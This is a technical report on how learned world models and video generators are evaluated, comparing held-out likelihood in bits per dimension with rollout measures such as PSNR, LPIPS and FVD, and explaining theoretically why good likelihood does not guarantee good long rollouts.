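# Held-out likelihood and rollout quality as measures of learned world models

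## World models, held-out likelihood and generated rollouts

A learned world model is a neural network that predicts how an environment will look a moment from now, or what state it will be in, usually given the action that a robot, player or program takes. Engineers use these models to test a robot's moves before the robot makes them and to train agents on simulated experience. They can evaluate a model by measuring how much probability it assigns to recordings it never saw in training, or by judging the futures it generates. These two methods can rank models differently. In *Scaling Autoregressive Video Models* (2019), Weissenborn, Täckström and Uszkoreit compared two large models of YouTube clips and found that the one that predicted test footage better generated worse videos.

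### What counts as a world model

The term "world model" has a narrow and a broad sense, which Yu, Zhang and colleagues set out in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026). In the narrow sense, a world model predicts what would follow if an agent took certain actions, so that a planner can compare the options. In the broad sense, it is any model that predicts or generates future states, whether or not it is used for planning. Roboticists tend to use the narrow sense. Hou, Li and colleagues, in *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), do not count a model that merely generates plausible video as a world model. Zidan, Pan and colleagues, in *World Models* (2026), require that the model respond to actions, run for many steps and serve some decision. But several of the clearest results on likelihood come from models of video with no recorded actions, so a comparison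 of the two measures has to use the broad sense.

A world model can score a complete recording by the probability it assigns to each next frame. It can also generate a continuation from only the opening frames and a list of actions.

### From one-step predictions to bits per dimension

Write $x_1, \dots, x_T$ for the frames of a clip and $a_t$ for the action taken just before frame $t$. The probability of the whole clip is a product of one-step predictions:

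$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T \mid a_1,\dots,a_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_{<t},\, a_{\le t})$$

Here $x_{<t}$ stands for all the frames before frame $t$. The product follows from the chain rule of probability and the assumption that later actions do not affect the current frame. *The Past Frames the Future* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of video models that generate step by step, uses the same product for every model it covers, because the product does not specify what kind of network makes each prediction. A model can also split a single step into one prediction for each colour value of each pixel.

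A clip has a great many colour values, so the product is absurdly small, and researchers work with its logarithm. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\sum_{t} \log_2 p(x_t \mid x_{<t},\, a_{\le t})$$

and lower is better. Held-out likelihood is this quantity on clips that the developers kept out of training. Dividing it by the number $D$ of predicted colour values gives bits per dimension, which allows comparison between clips of different sizes. The model usually gets one or a few true frames for free at the start, and those do not count towards the average.

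Suppose a clip has one given frame and two frames to predict, each of 2 × 2 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so $D = 24$. If the model assigns probability $2^{-30}$ to the first predicted frame and $2^{-18}$ to the second, given the true frames before it, their joint probability is $2^{-48}$. The NLL is 48 bits, and the score is 48/24 = 2 bits per dimension. A model that assigned equal probability to all 256 levels of each colour value would score 8.

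*Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) explains that, for images, the figure is the number of bits per colour value that a compression program built on the model would need, apart from a small overhead. Averaging hides how large the totals are. Fifteen frames of 64 × 64 colour video, a size that Weissenborn and colleagues scored, hold 184,320 colour values. A lead of 0.01 bits per dimension therefore comes to about 1,843 bits over a clip, so the better model gives the real footage a probability about $2^{1843}$ times higher.

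No model can drive its NLL to zero if the world has some randomness of its own. Li, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models*, built a test environment called Teleport, where a doorway sends the agent to one of two places with equal probability. The best possible forecast gives each place one half and pays $-\log_2 \tfrac12 = 1$ bit whenever the agent steps through. A model that bets 90% on the upper exit pays 0.15 bits when it is right and 3.32 when it is wrong, or 1.74 on average. The surplus of 0.74 bits is its excess loss. In general,

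$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{NLL}] = H(\text{data}) + \mathrm{KL}(\text{data}\,\|\,\text{model})$$

where the entropy $H$ is the unavoidable part and the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities lie from the true ones, is the excess. For natural video nobody knows $H$. A score of 1.2 bits per dimension might be close to perfect or a long way off.

### Exact likelihoods, bounds and stand-ins

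Not every model can produce an NLL. Two families can compute it exactly, which *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) attributes to constraints on how their networks are built. One family, autoregressive models, predicts each small piece of the data from all the pieces before it. For a colour value, the model predicts a probability for each possible level, and scoring means looking up the probability of the level that occurred.

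A normalising flow takes another route. It is an invertible function $f$ that maps a frame $x$ to a code of the same size, over which the model keeps a simple distribution $p_0$. The density of the frame is then

$$p(x) = p_0(f(x))\,\left|\det J_f(x)\right|$$

where the determinant corrects for how much $f$ stretches or squeezes the space around $x$. To turn this into a world model, Li and colleagues let $p_0$ depend on the history and the action: a second network predicts the mean and spread of the next frame's code. The word "exact" needs a footnote, though. They add Gaussian noise to the frames in training, so the likelihood is exact for slightly noisy frames. Gu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *STARFlow-V*, a flow for 480p video, add noise too, and their flow models the output of a separately trained compression network, so their exact likelihood is a likelihood of compressed codes.

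Variational autoencoders assume hidden variables behind each frame. Computing the exact likelihood would require summing over every setting of those variables, so researchers report an upper bound on the NLL instead. Much the same is true of diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from corrupted frames and generate by starting from pure noise. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) and *Variational Diffusion Models* (2021) both report bounds, in bits per dimension, on small images. This puts both kinds of model at a disadvantage in any table where another model has an exact figure, because their true NLL may be lower than the reported one by an unknown amount.

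There is a costlier way. One can treat a diffusion model, or its close relative the flow-matching model, as a flow that runs in continuous time and carries noise $x_0$ to data $x_1$ with a learned velocity $v$. Then

$$\log p(x_1) = \log p_0(x_0) - \int_0^1 \operatorname{div} v(x_t, t)\, dt$$

The divergence term has the same role as the determinant above. Ai, He and colleagues (2025) report in *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models* that computing a single likelihood accurately usually takes 100 to 1,000 runs of the network, which is a lot of computation for video. *ReWorld* (2026), which trains a generator of robot videos, treats the calculation as intractable and uses the denoising loss instead. The more easily the model removes noise from a clip, the more likely the clip is taken to be. This loss may well rank clips sensibly, but it is not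 a probability and should not be compared with a figure in bits. Generative adversarial networks, an older family of image and video generators, do not provide a likelihood that can be computed, so one can judge them only by what they generate.

### Likelihood numbers that do not compare

Many world models predict discrete codes, called tokens, rather than pixels. A tokeniser, itself a trained network, compresses each frame into a short list of tokens. The robot model in *FutureWorlds* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) learns this way, by minimising the average NLL per token. This average is a valid way to compare two predictors only if they share a tokeniser, because otherwise they are predicting different tokens.

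In *Latent Video Transformer*, Rakhimov, Artemov and colleagues (2020) compress each 64 × 64 frame of robot footage into a 16 × 16 grid, with either one code or four at each position. Their frame-by-frame model scores 1.28 bits per code in the first setting and 1.53 in the second. Because the four-code model has 1,024 codes per frame to predict instead of 256, its total is about 1,567 bits per frame, compared with 328 for the one-code model. The extra codes make the reconstructed frames more accurate, reducing their squared error from 0.0016 to 0.0004. On the same footage, the large pixel model of Weissenborn and colleagues scored 1.35 bits per dimension. That is close to 1.28 bits per code, but it amounts to about 16,600 bits per frame, fifty times the one-code model's total. Rakhimov and colleagues suggest in a footnote that readers can take the latent figure as a lower bound on the pixel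 figure, which works for totals but not for averages over different numbers of values.

Losses are not comparable across image tokenisers even when the tokenisers have the same number of codes in the vocabulary and the same entropy at each position. *When Worse is Better* (2024) describes tokenisers matched in this way that still led to different losses in the model trained on top of them. The problem is milder for language models, because tokenisation preserves the text, whereas image tokenisers discard detail and differ in which detail they discard. Text tokenisers do cut the same text into different numbers of tokens, so many researchers divide the loss by the number of bytes instead, although *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) points out that the result still depends on the tokeniser.

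Likelihood can also mislead when a continuous model is fitted to whole-number data. Recorded colour values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, but flows and diffusion models treat them as points on a continuous line and return densities, which can exceed 1. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) explain in *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models* that a model can put an ever narrower spike on each whole number and so raise its likelihood without limit, even on test data. A spike one thousandth of a unit wide has a density of 1,000, which adds nearly 10 bits per colour value to the model's log-likelihood, although the spike reflects only the fact that colour values are whole numbers.

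The usual remedy is to add uniform random noise $u$ between 0 and 1 to each value before scoring. For a continuous model with density $q$, let $Q(x)$ be the probability that $q$ puts on the unit interval above each whole number. Then, as Theis and colleagues show,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,u}\left[\log q(x+u)\right] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log Q(x)\right]$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary likelihood for 8-bit data, so the noisy score can be fairly compared with a pixel model's, though it is slightly pessimistic. The comparison is not guaranteed to be fair for scores computed with Gaussian noise of a chosen width. Even rescaling the colours from 0–255 to 0–1 shifts a density score by about 8 bits per dimension unless the score is corrected.

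### Running the model forward

Scoring and generation use the same one-step predictor but give it different histories. To score a clip, the model predicts frame 10 from the true frames 1 to 9, then frame 11 from the true frames 1 to 10, even if it would have generated a different frame 10. Models are usually trained the same way, a method known as teacher forcing, which *Next Forcing* (2026) calls the standard approach for action-conditioned world models.

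A rollout starts from true frames. The model then draws the next frame from its own predicted distribution, adds it to the history as if it were real, and draws again. The number of frames generated this way is the horizon. In the flow of Li and colleagues, one draw amounts to $\hat z = \mu + \sigma \odot \epsilon$, the predicted mean plus the predicted spread times fresh random noise. In a diffusion model, each draw is itself a loop of denoising steps. In both cases, the model uses frame 5 to predict frame 6, including any flaws in it, so mistakes can grow along the rollout. Researchers call this error accumulation, and they call the underlying mismatch exposure bias. The model learned from clean histories but, as *LIVE* (2026) describes for video world models, now has to predict from its own imperfect ones. An NLL computed in the standard way does not test the model on histories it generated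 itself.

A tester can replay the recorded actions in the model, which allows a frame-by-frame comparison with the recording. Alternatively, a policy, the program that chooses a robot's actions, can react to the generated frames. Yu and colleagues call this closed-loop evaluation. The recording then soon stops being a useful reference, because the policy may take actions that the recorded robot never took.

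Generation also has a setting that scoring lacks, the sampling temperature $\tau$, which replaces each predicted probability $p_k$ with one proportional to $p_k^{1/\tau}$ before the draw. At $\tau = 1$ nothing changes. At $\tau = 0.9$, probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 become 0.92 and 0.08, and a small shift like this applies to every colour value of every frame. Weissenborn and colleagues generated their test videos at 0.9 because the results looked better, and they describe this as a mild form of mode dropping, which means leaving out some of the rarer things in the data. They report bits per dimension for the model without this adjustment, so the two columns of their results table describe slightly different distributions. The same is true whenever a developer tunes the temperature to make samples look better.

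### Measures of a rollout

Some measures need the true future, the frames that the camera recorded after the opening. The oldest is PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which compares two frames pixel by pixel:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is computed from the mean squared error (MSE) between the two frames. A typical error of 10 levels out of 255 gives a PSNR of about 28 decibels, and higher is better. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares local structure in the frames instead of raw pixel differences, and higher is also better. LPIPS passes both frames through a trained vision network and measures the distance between the resulting internal features, so lower is better.

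Most current work on robots uses these measures. Wu and colleagues use all three measures to compare 32-frame rollouts with the recordings on 128 held-out trajectories from each of three datasets. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) replays recorded actions for 29 frames on one set of trajectories, rolls out 59 frames on another, and reports LPIPS.

Other measures need real videos but not the particular future that followed a given opening. They compare a pile of generated videos with a pile of real ones. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) does this for still images, and *Video Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that on single frames it fails to measure coherence over time. It could hardly do otherwise: shuffle the frames of every video and the pile of frames is the same. Unterthiner, Marinier and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Accurate Generative Models of Video*, introduced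 the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) to fill the gap. They run whole clips through a network that had learned to recognise human actions in YouTube videos, record its output for each clip, and fit a Gaussian distribution to the real clips and another to the generated ones. With means $\mu_R, \mu_G$ and covariances $\Sigma_R, \Sigma_G$,

$$\mathrm{FVD} = \left|\mu_R-\mu_G\right|^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_R+\Sigma_G-2(\Sigma_R\Sigma_G)^{1/2}\right)$$

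If the network returned a single number per clip, the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) would be the squared difference of the two means plus the squared difference of the two standard deviations. A model's score can therefore worsen because its videos look wrong or because they are too alike. Lower is better, but models don't reach zero in practice. Unterthiner and colleagues found that even two samples of real videos from the same dataset score above zero, and that the score depends on how many videos are used. FVD is still the usual metric for video generators, although *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance* (2024) showed that it gives more weight to how the frames look than to how they move.

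A forced-choice test does not use the network. Raters watch two videos and choose which is real, or which is better. If they cannot tell real videos from generated ones, they will be right half the time.

### Coherence, and the future that happened

What people want from a rollout is mostly coherence, and none of these scores measures it directly. The word is vague until one breaks it into properties that somebody could check on a given video:

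- Objects persist. A ball that a robot arm hides for a few frames comes back with the same shape and colour, and no second ball turns up at the edge of the picture.
- Motion is plausible. Things do not pass through each other, jump or freeze halfway through a movement.
- Actions have their effects. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) warns of models that preserve the scene and move a robot's arm convincingly, yet get wrong whether the gripper touches the object or whether the object moves.
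- The picture holds up. Weissenborn and colleagues report continuations that washed out entirely after a few frames, and others in which the colours "exploded".

A rollout can pass all these checks and still differ from the recording. In the Teleport recording, the agent steps through the doorway and comes out at the lower exit. A rollout that puts it at the upper exit is a fully valid future, but it scores lower on PSNR because it differs from the recording.

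Worse, PSNR favors predictions that average the possible outcomes. Suppose a pixel will be 0 or 200 with equal probability. A model that samples one of these outcomes has a squared error of 0 half the time and 40,000 the other half, for an average of 20,000. A model that always predicts 100 has an error of 10,000 every time, so it scores better even though its grey pixel never occurs. This is why Weissenborn and colleagues say that PSNR strongly favors blurry videos. Likelihood treats the same pixel differently. A forecast that gives each outcome a probability of one half has a loss of one bit whichever occurs, and no other forecast has a lower average loss. A model that puts nearly all its probability on 100 has a high loss every time.

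## Theory: why high likelihood does not guarantee good samples

A model with the lowest possible NLL generates perfect samples, because its distribution matches that of the data. But in high dimensions, a model with nearly the lowest NLL can still generate poor samples. Theis and colleagues show why with a two-line argument that they credit to van den Oord and Dambre (2015).

### A model that is 99% noise

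Take a very good video model $p$ and a terrible one $q$ that sets every colour value at random. Build a third model $m$ that looks at the opening frames and tosses a weighted coin. One time in a hundred it continues the clip with $p$, and otherwise it produces static. The probability it gives to a recorded continuation $x$ is

$$m(x) = 0.01\,p(x) + 0.99\,q(x) \;\ge\; 0.01\,p(x)$$

and therefore

$$-\log m(x) \;\le\; -\log p(x) + \log 100$$

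Although 99 of every 100 rollouts are static and only the rest come from $p$, the model still gives the recording at least a hundredth of the probability that $p$ gave it, because the static can only add probability. The log-likelihood of the entire clip, however long it is, therefore falls by at most $\ln 100 \approx 4.61$ nats (the unit for natural logarithms), or 6.64 bits.

Theis and colleagues made this point for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour photographs, where the log-likelihoods of two models can differ by thousands of nats. For video, the loss in log-likelihood is even smaller relative to the differences between models. Spread over the 184,320 colour values of a 15-frame clip, it is at most about 0.00004 bits per dimension. Researchers usually report two decimal places, so the good model and the static generator would normally have the same reported score.

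The good model's share could be far smaller than 1%. A share of $\varepsilon$ lowers the log-likelihood of a clip by at most $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits. If a difference of 0.01 bits per dimension, or 1,843 bits per clip, is negligible, then $\varepsilon$ can be as small as $2^{-1843}$, and in practice every clip sampled from the mixture would be static.

### The direction of the KL divergence

The mixture can have a good likelihood and still produce bad samples because the NLL depends only on the probability the model gives to the recorded clip. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls such scores local and cites a proof that, under regularity conditions, the logarithmic score is essentially the only local score that rewards honest forecasts. Some statisticians favor locality because they think a forecast should be judged only by the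 probability it gave to what happened. Atmospheric scientists have objected that a forecast should get some credit for a near miss. For a world model, locality means that the score for a clip is the same whether the remaining probability lies on other plausible futures or on garbage.

Averaged over many clips, this produces an asymmetry. The excess loss is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{data}\,\|\,\text{model}) = \sum_x \text{data}(x)\,\log_2\frac{\text{data}(x)}{\text{model}(x)}$$

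and each term carries the weight $\text{data}(x)$. Where the data have no probability, the term is zero whatever the model does there. Where the data have some probability and the model has almost none, the term is huge.

The Teleport doorway has two equally likely exits and is simple enough to check by hand. Suppose one model sometimes puts the agent inside the wall, and another almost always predicts the upper exit.

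| | Upper exit | Lower exit | Inside the wall | Average NLL | Impossible rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True odds | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1.00 bits | 0% |
| Spread-out model | 45% | 45% | 10% | 1.15 bits | 10% |
| Narrow model | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0% | 4.98 bits | 0% |

The spread-out model has a much higher likelihood, although a tenth of its rollouts show something impossible and every rollout from the narrow model is a possible future. If the narrow model assigned the lower exit zero probability, its loss would be infinite.

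Swapping the two distributions to get $\mathrm{KL}(\text{model}\,\|\,\text{data})$ reverses the ranking, because the spread-out model's divergence becomes infinite while the narrow model's is about 0.99 bits. But computing this divergence requires the true probability of each generated video, which nobody knows. The narrow model also isn't clearly better, since a planner that relied on it would hardly ever prepare for the lower exit.

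Theis and colleagues illustrate the same asymmetry by fitting a single round Gaussian to data that form several clusters. Minimising the KL divergence gives a wide Gaussian that covers all the data but also puts a lot of probability where there are no data. Minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is related to the training objective of generative adversarial networks, gives a Gaussian that fits one cluster well and ignores the rest.

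Likelihood does come with a guarantee about samples, but a very demanding one. Let $S$ be the set of clips that could really occur. Jensen's inequality gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{data}\,\|\,\text{model}) \;\ge\; \log_2\frac{1}{\text{model}(S)}$$

so a model with an excess loss of $E$ bits per clip generates possible clips at least a fraction $2^{-E}$ of the time. To be sure that 90% of samples are possible, one needs $E$ below 0.15 bits per clip, which is less than a millionth of a bit per dimension. At 6.64 bits the guarantee has dropped to 1%, and the mixture shows that it cannot be improved. With the entropy of natural video unknown, nobody can check whether a model meets such a standard.

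### Strict propriety and the ranking of wrong models

A defender of likelihood can point out that the logarithmic score is strictly proper. In the definition of Gneiting and Raftery, a score is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected result by stating the true distribution, and strictly proper if no other forecast does as well. For the NLL,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[-\log m(x)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[-\log P(x)]$$

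with equality only when $m = P$. This is a real advantage over PSNR, which, as the grey pixel showed, can favour a forecast that never comes true.

But strict propriety only says which model comes first. Every trained video model is wrong somewhere, and the definition says nothing about the order of two wrong models. That order depends on which strictly proper score one picks. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, compare two forecasts of a normally distributed quantity, both with the right mean. One has double the true variance and the other has half. If $r$ is the ratio of the forecast's standard deviation to the true one, the excess loss in bits is

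$$\log_2 r + \frac{1}{2\ln 2}\left(\frac{1}{r^2}-1\right)$$

which comes to 0.14 bits for the wide forecast and 0.22 for the narrow one. The logarithmic score therefore prefers the wide forecast. The continuous ranked probability score, which is also strictly proper for forecasts like these but gives credit for near misses, prefers the narrow one.

Buchweitz and colleagues found the same pattern in real forecasts of Covid-19 deaths, where teams with relatively flat forecasts generally ranked at least as high under the logarithmic score as under the other score. But they also give families of distributions for which the logarithmic score favours the narrow forecast. *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* concludes more generally that all suitable losses give the same ranking if every forecaster has a correctly specified model without estimation error and their information is nested. When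 the models are misspecified, the ranking usually depends on the loss.

In video, sampling from a forecast that is too wide at each pixel produces grain. The logarithmic score penalizes this less than a forecast that is too narrow, but a viewer might not consider it the smaller error.

### Where the bits lie

In the mixture argument, a severe flaw in the model barely lowers its likelihood. A trivial improvement can also raise likelihood a lot, which is just as important.

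Suppose two models are scored on a clip in which a robot arm passes in front of a ball. Model B predicts the ball correctly but overestimates the spread of the camera's sensor noise by 9%. By the formula above, with $r = 1.09$, this lowers its log-likelihood by 0.01 bits per colour value, or 1,843 bits over the clip. Model A has the noise exactly right but gives a one-in-a-million chance that the ball will still be there when the arm moves away. The ball is still there in the recording, so this error lowers A's log-likelihood by $\log_2 1{,}000{,}000$, or about 20 bits.

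Model A's log-likelihood is higher by roughly 1,823 bits, but the ball vanishes in nearly all of its rollouts. Model B's rollouts are slightly too grainy, which few people would notice. Model A could lose about 90 objects per clip in this way and still have the better likelihood.

The numbers are made up, but the code length of trained image models is divided in a similar way. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* breaks down the code length of its best image generator on CIFAR-10. Of about 3.75 bits per dimension, 1.97 are used to correct errors too small to see, averaging 0.95 levels on the 0–255 scale. The paper also reports results for a model trained on the true likelihood bound instead of a simplified loss that gives less weight to the nearly noise-free steps. The bound improved slightly, from 3.75 to 3.70 bits per dimension, but the FID (lower is better) got much worse, from 3.17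 to 13.51.

A cleaner test comes from Esfandiari, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Likelihood–Quality Trade-off in Diffusion Models by Merging Pretrained Experts*. The early denoising steps of a diffusion model settle the layout, and the last ones adjust pixel values by amounts that are almost imperceptible. They took one model built for image quality and another built for likelihood, and switched from the first to the second for the last steps only. On CIFAR-10 the results were:

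| | NLL (bits per dimension) | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Image-quality model alone | 3.21 | 2.02 |
| Switch for the last steps | 2.63 | 2.01 |
| Likelihood model alone | 2.64 | 9.37 |

The switch improved likelihood by 0.58 bits per dimension, about 1,780 bits per image, but barely changed FID. Almost all of the likelihood difference between the two original models therefore came from detail that FID does not measure. Someone choosing by likelihood alone would prefer the likelihood model to the image-quality model by a wide margin and get clearly worse pictures.

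Another test changes the data instead of the model. *Autoregressive Generative Modeling with Noise Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2022) shifts colour values in test images up or down by one level. People can hardly see the difference, but the NLL rises enough to undermine, if not wipe out, recent progress in density modelling. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (Shen, Gan and Ling, 2025), which deliberately trains for likelihood, also describes it as inherently sensitive to fine detail and exact pixel values.

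All of this evidence comes from still images, most of them tiny. The problem may be worse in video, because earlier frames reveal most of the layout while sensor noise is new in every frame. Models that predict compressed tokens should be less affected, since the tokeniser has already removed much of the noise. Over 15 frames, a 20-bit mistake about a ball would be 0.4% of the total bits for the one-code latent model of Rakhimov and colleagues, compared with 0.008% for the large pixel model of Weissenborn and colleagues. Even the larger share would be easy to miss in an average over a test set.

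### Good samples with poor likelihood

The argument also runs the other way. Suppose a model simply stores its $N$ training clips $x_1,\dots,x_N$, and generates by picking one at random and adding a trace of noise:

$$q(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathcal{N}(x;\,x_n,\,\varepsilon^2 I)$$

Theis and colleagues point out that such a lookup table generates convincing samples but has very poor likelihood on unseen data. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one colour level, and the closest stored clip differs from a test clip by a typical error of 10 levels, which would be a lucky match. The table then needs about 73 bits per dimension, compared with 8 for guessing every colour value at random.

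A table like this should score very well on FVD and fool raters in a forced-choice test, since its clips are practically real footage. But it is useless as a world model because it cannot show what happens when the robot does something not in the recordings.

Checking samples for copies of training data is a weak safeguard. Theis and colleagues found that shifting CIFAR-10 images by two pixels, which hardly changes how they look, was enough to change which training image counted as the nearest. A model that stored slightly altered training images would therefore pass the usual nearest-neighbor check. *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) argues more broadly that if a model can leave out parts of the data, the quality of its samples no longer shows how well it has learned the distribution.

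If the lookup table replaces the static in the 99% mixture, nearly every sample looks real, and the log-likelihood again falls by at most 4.61 nats. A developer could therefore make a model's samples look much better or much worse with almost no effect on its NLL.

Grading generated clips one at a time by the probability a good model gives them does not work. *What makes an image realistic?* (Theis, 2024) illustrates why with a coin that lands heads very slightly more than half the time. The most probable long sequence is all heads, but anyone who saw it would suspect a fault. Similarly, a video clip with no sensor noise can be more probable than any single real recording. Asking for a typical probability instead of a high one does not solve the problem, because with a fair coin every sequence of the same length is equally probable, so all heads has a typical probability too.

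### Whether trained models resemble the mixture

Nobody would deliberately build a model that outputs noise 99% of the time, and no study in this report found that training had produced one. The more important question is whether training for likelihood leaves a smaller probability of bad outputs that is still high enough to spoil samples.

There is decent evidence that language models leave some probability on words that should have almost none. In *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) treat a model's prediction for the next word as a mixture of the true distribution and a nearly uniform one. They attribute this to the asymmetry of the KL divergence. The loss is enormous when a word appears that the model gave almost no probability, so training leaves a little probability on every word. The mixture is an idealised assumption, as they acknowledge,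 but it explains why excluding improbable words before each draw improves long texts so much. They also mix a uniform distribution into a simple model that predicts each word from the previous four. The resulting model writes sensibly until it draws one stray word, then produces gibberish. How one bad draw affects later ones is a separate problem, covered by the theory of long rollouts.

Diffusion models seem to produce similar outliers. In *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on a two-dimensional toy dataset and found that many of its samples fell well outside the region where the data lie. They attribute these outliers to the pressure to cover every training example, including rare ones that the model has not learned properly. As they acknowledge, diffusion training isn't exactly maximum likelihood, but the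 two are closely related.

Their remedy also tests the explanation. They run a weaker version of the same model alongside the main one and push each denoising step away from the weaker model's output, on the theory that both make the same mistakes but the weaker one makes them more strongly. In one experiment, they damaged a good image model, raising its FID from 2.56 to 4.98, then guided it with a more heavily damaged copy whose FID was 15.00. This brought the FID down to 2.55. The guidance doesn't change the main model's weights, so a likelihood computed from that model alone stays the same even though the samples improve greatly.

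Removing improbable tokens can also degrade generated video. *Entropy-Guided k-Guard Sampling for Long-Horizon Autoregressive Video Generation* (2026) describes token-based driving models that repeat patterns and lose the texture of roads and vegetation when the sampler keeps too few candidates. Its method always keeps at least three. So a bad tail of improbable tokens can't fully explain poor rollouts.

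There are good reasons to doubt that the conflict between likelihood and sample quality is inevitable. *Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2018) argues that the trade-off assumes a model of fixed capacity, and that a larger model trained for likelihood might both cover the data and generate good samples. Strict propriety also supports this view, at least in the limit. *Flow-GAN* (2017) trained normalising flows in three ways. Likelihood training gave impressive likelihoods but poor samples, adversarial training gave good samples but an NLL that mostly worsened during training, and a combined objective did well on both. The merged diffusion model of Esfandiari and colleagues also did well on both.

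Theis and colleagues mention a 2013 study by Gerhard and others in which models with better likelihoods produced samples that fooled people more often. The images were small patches and all the models had been trained to minimise KL divergence, so the correlation might not hold between models trained for different objectives. This suggests that likelihood is more trustworthy for comparing versions of one model than for comparing different kinds of model. Published comparisons are needed to show how real video models behave.

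### When the noisy mixture is still a good model

The static generator is less useless than it sounds. Theis and colleagues consider tasks such as classifying an image or inpainting it, which means filling in missing pixels. Let $x$ be the part that the model can see and $y$ the part it has to predict. The mixture's prediction is

$$\alpha\,p(y\mid x) + (1-\alpha)\,q(y\mid x), \qquad \alpha = \sigma\big(\ln p(x) - \ln q(x) - \ln 99\big)$$

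where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which is close to 1 for large positive inputs. A real image is vastly more probable under $p$ than under $q$, so $\alpha$ is practically 1 and the mixture predicts as well as $p$ does. Its samples are terrible and its answers are excellent.

Generating a rollout from real opening frames is a kind of inpainting, so the point also applies to world models. The result depends on when the coin is tossed. Suppose it is tossed once for the whole clip, including the opening. One real 64 × 64 frame has 12,288 colour values. If $p$ needs 3 bits for each and random guessing needs 8, that frame favours $p$ by about 61,000 bits, while the coin favours static by only 6.6 bits. Given a real opening, this model almost always continues with $p$, and its rollouts are good. It would generate static only when producing a clip from scratch.

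In the model at the start of this section, the coin toss comes after the opening frames, so those frames reveal nothing about the result. Because 99% of the model's rollouts are static, an engineer could not use it as a simulator, but could still trust it to score finished recordings. If the engineer used it to compare how well two action sequences explain a real video, its ranking would nearly always match the ranking under $p$, because static contributes almost nothing to the probability of real footage.

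## Theory: from one-step likelihood to long rollouts

In the mixture of good video and static, a single coin toss decides whether the whole clip is static. Rollouts often go wrong more gradually, as errors accumulate from frame to frame. Held-out likelihood scores each prediction given the true earlier frames, so it is unclear how well it measures this accumulation.

### True pasts and generated pasts

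Let $P$ be the true distribution of a clip and $M$ the model's distribution, both for the same opening frames and actions. Each is a product of one-step predictions, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum over frames:

$$\log\frac{P(x)}{M(x)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{P(x_t\mid x_{<t},a_{\le t})}{M(x_t\mid x_{<t},a_{\le t})}$$

Averaging over real clips gives the chain rule for the KL divergence:

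$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim P}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid x_{<t},a_{\le t})\,\|\,M(\cdot\mid x_{<t},a_{\le t})\big)\Big]$$

The left side is the excess loss on the clip, and every past $x_{<t}$ on the right side comes from $P$. A past that only the model would produce, such as one containing a frame in which the robot has two arms, has no weight in any term, so the model's predictions after it don't affect the score.

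To measure one-step errors along a rollout, one would draw the pasts from $M$ instead. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) does this for a small language model that learns to imitate a large one. It adds up the KL divergence between the two models along reference answers, then along the small model's own answers, and the gap between the two totals widens as the text gets longer. This works because the large model gives probabilities for the next word after any text. A video rollout, however, can reach a physically impossible state, such as a two-armed robot with only one arm. The physical world provides no probabilities for what follows such a state, so the one-step error there is undefined.

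### A 1% chance of breaking

*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that writes perfectly but has a $1/T$ chance at each word of switching permanently to random words. The video equivalent for $T = 100$ is a model that predicts perfectly but has a 1% chance at each frame of permanently breaking the picture.

Given a true past, this model assigns the next real frame 99% of the probability it should have. Its excess loss is therefore

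$$-\log_2 0.99 = 0.0145 \text{ bits per frame}$$

or about one millionth of a bit per dimension for 64 × 64 colour video. But a rollout survives only if it avoids breaking at every step, and the chance of that is $0.99^T$.

| Horizon | Excess loss on the clip | Excess per dimension | Rollouts broken by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 frames | 0.22 bits | 0.0000012 bits | 14% |
| 100 frames | 1.45 bits | 0.0000012 bits | 63% |
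| 300 frames | 4.35 bits | 0.0000012 bits | 95% |

The surviving share is exactly $2^{-E}$, where $E$ is the excess loss on the clip, which equals the lower bound that Jensen's inequality gives for the share of possible clips. The likelihood reveals the problem only when it is totalled over the whole clip. Dividing by the number of frames and colour values hides the problem because it removes the dependence on the horizon.

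A second model might behave identically until it produces a broken frame, then restore the picture in the next one. The two models would have the same likelihood on any amount of held-out real footage, because no recorded past contains a broken frame. But in a 100-frame rollout, about 1% of the second model's frames would be broken on average, compared with 37% for the first, which never recovers.

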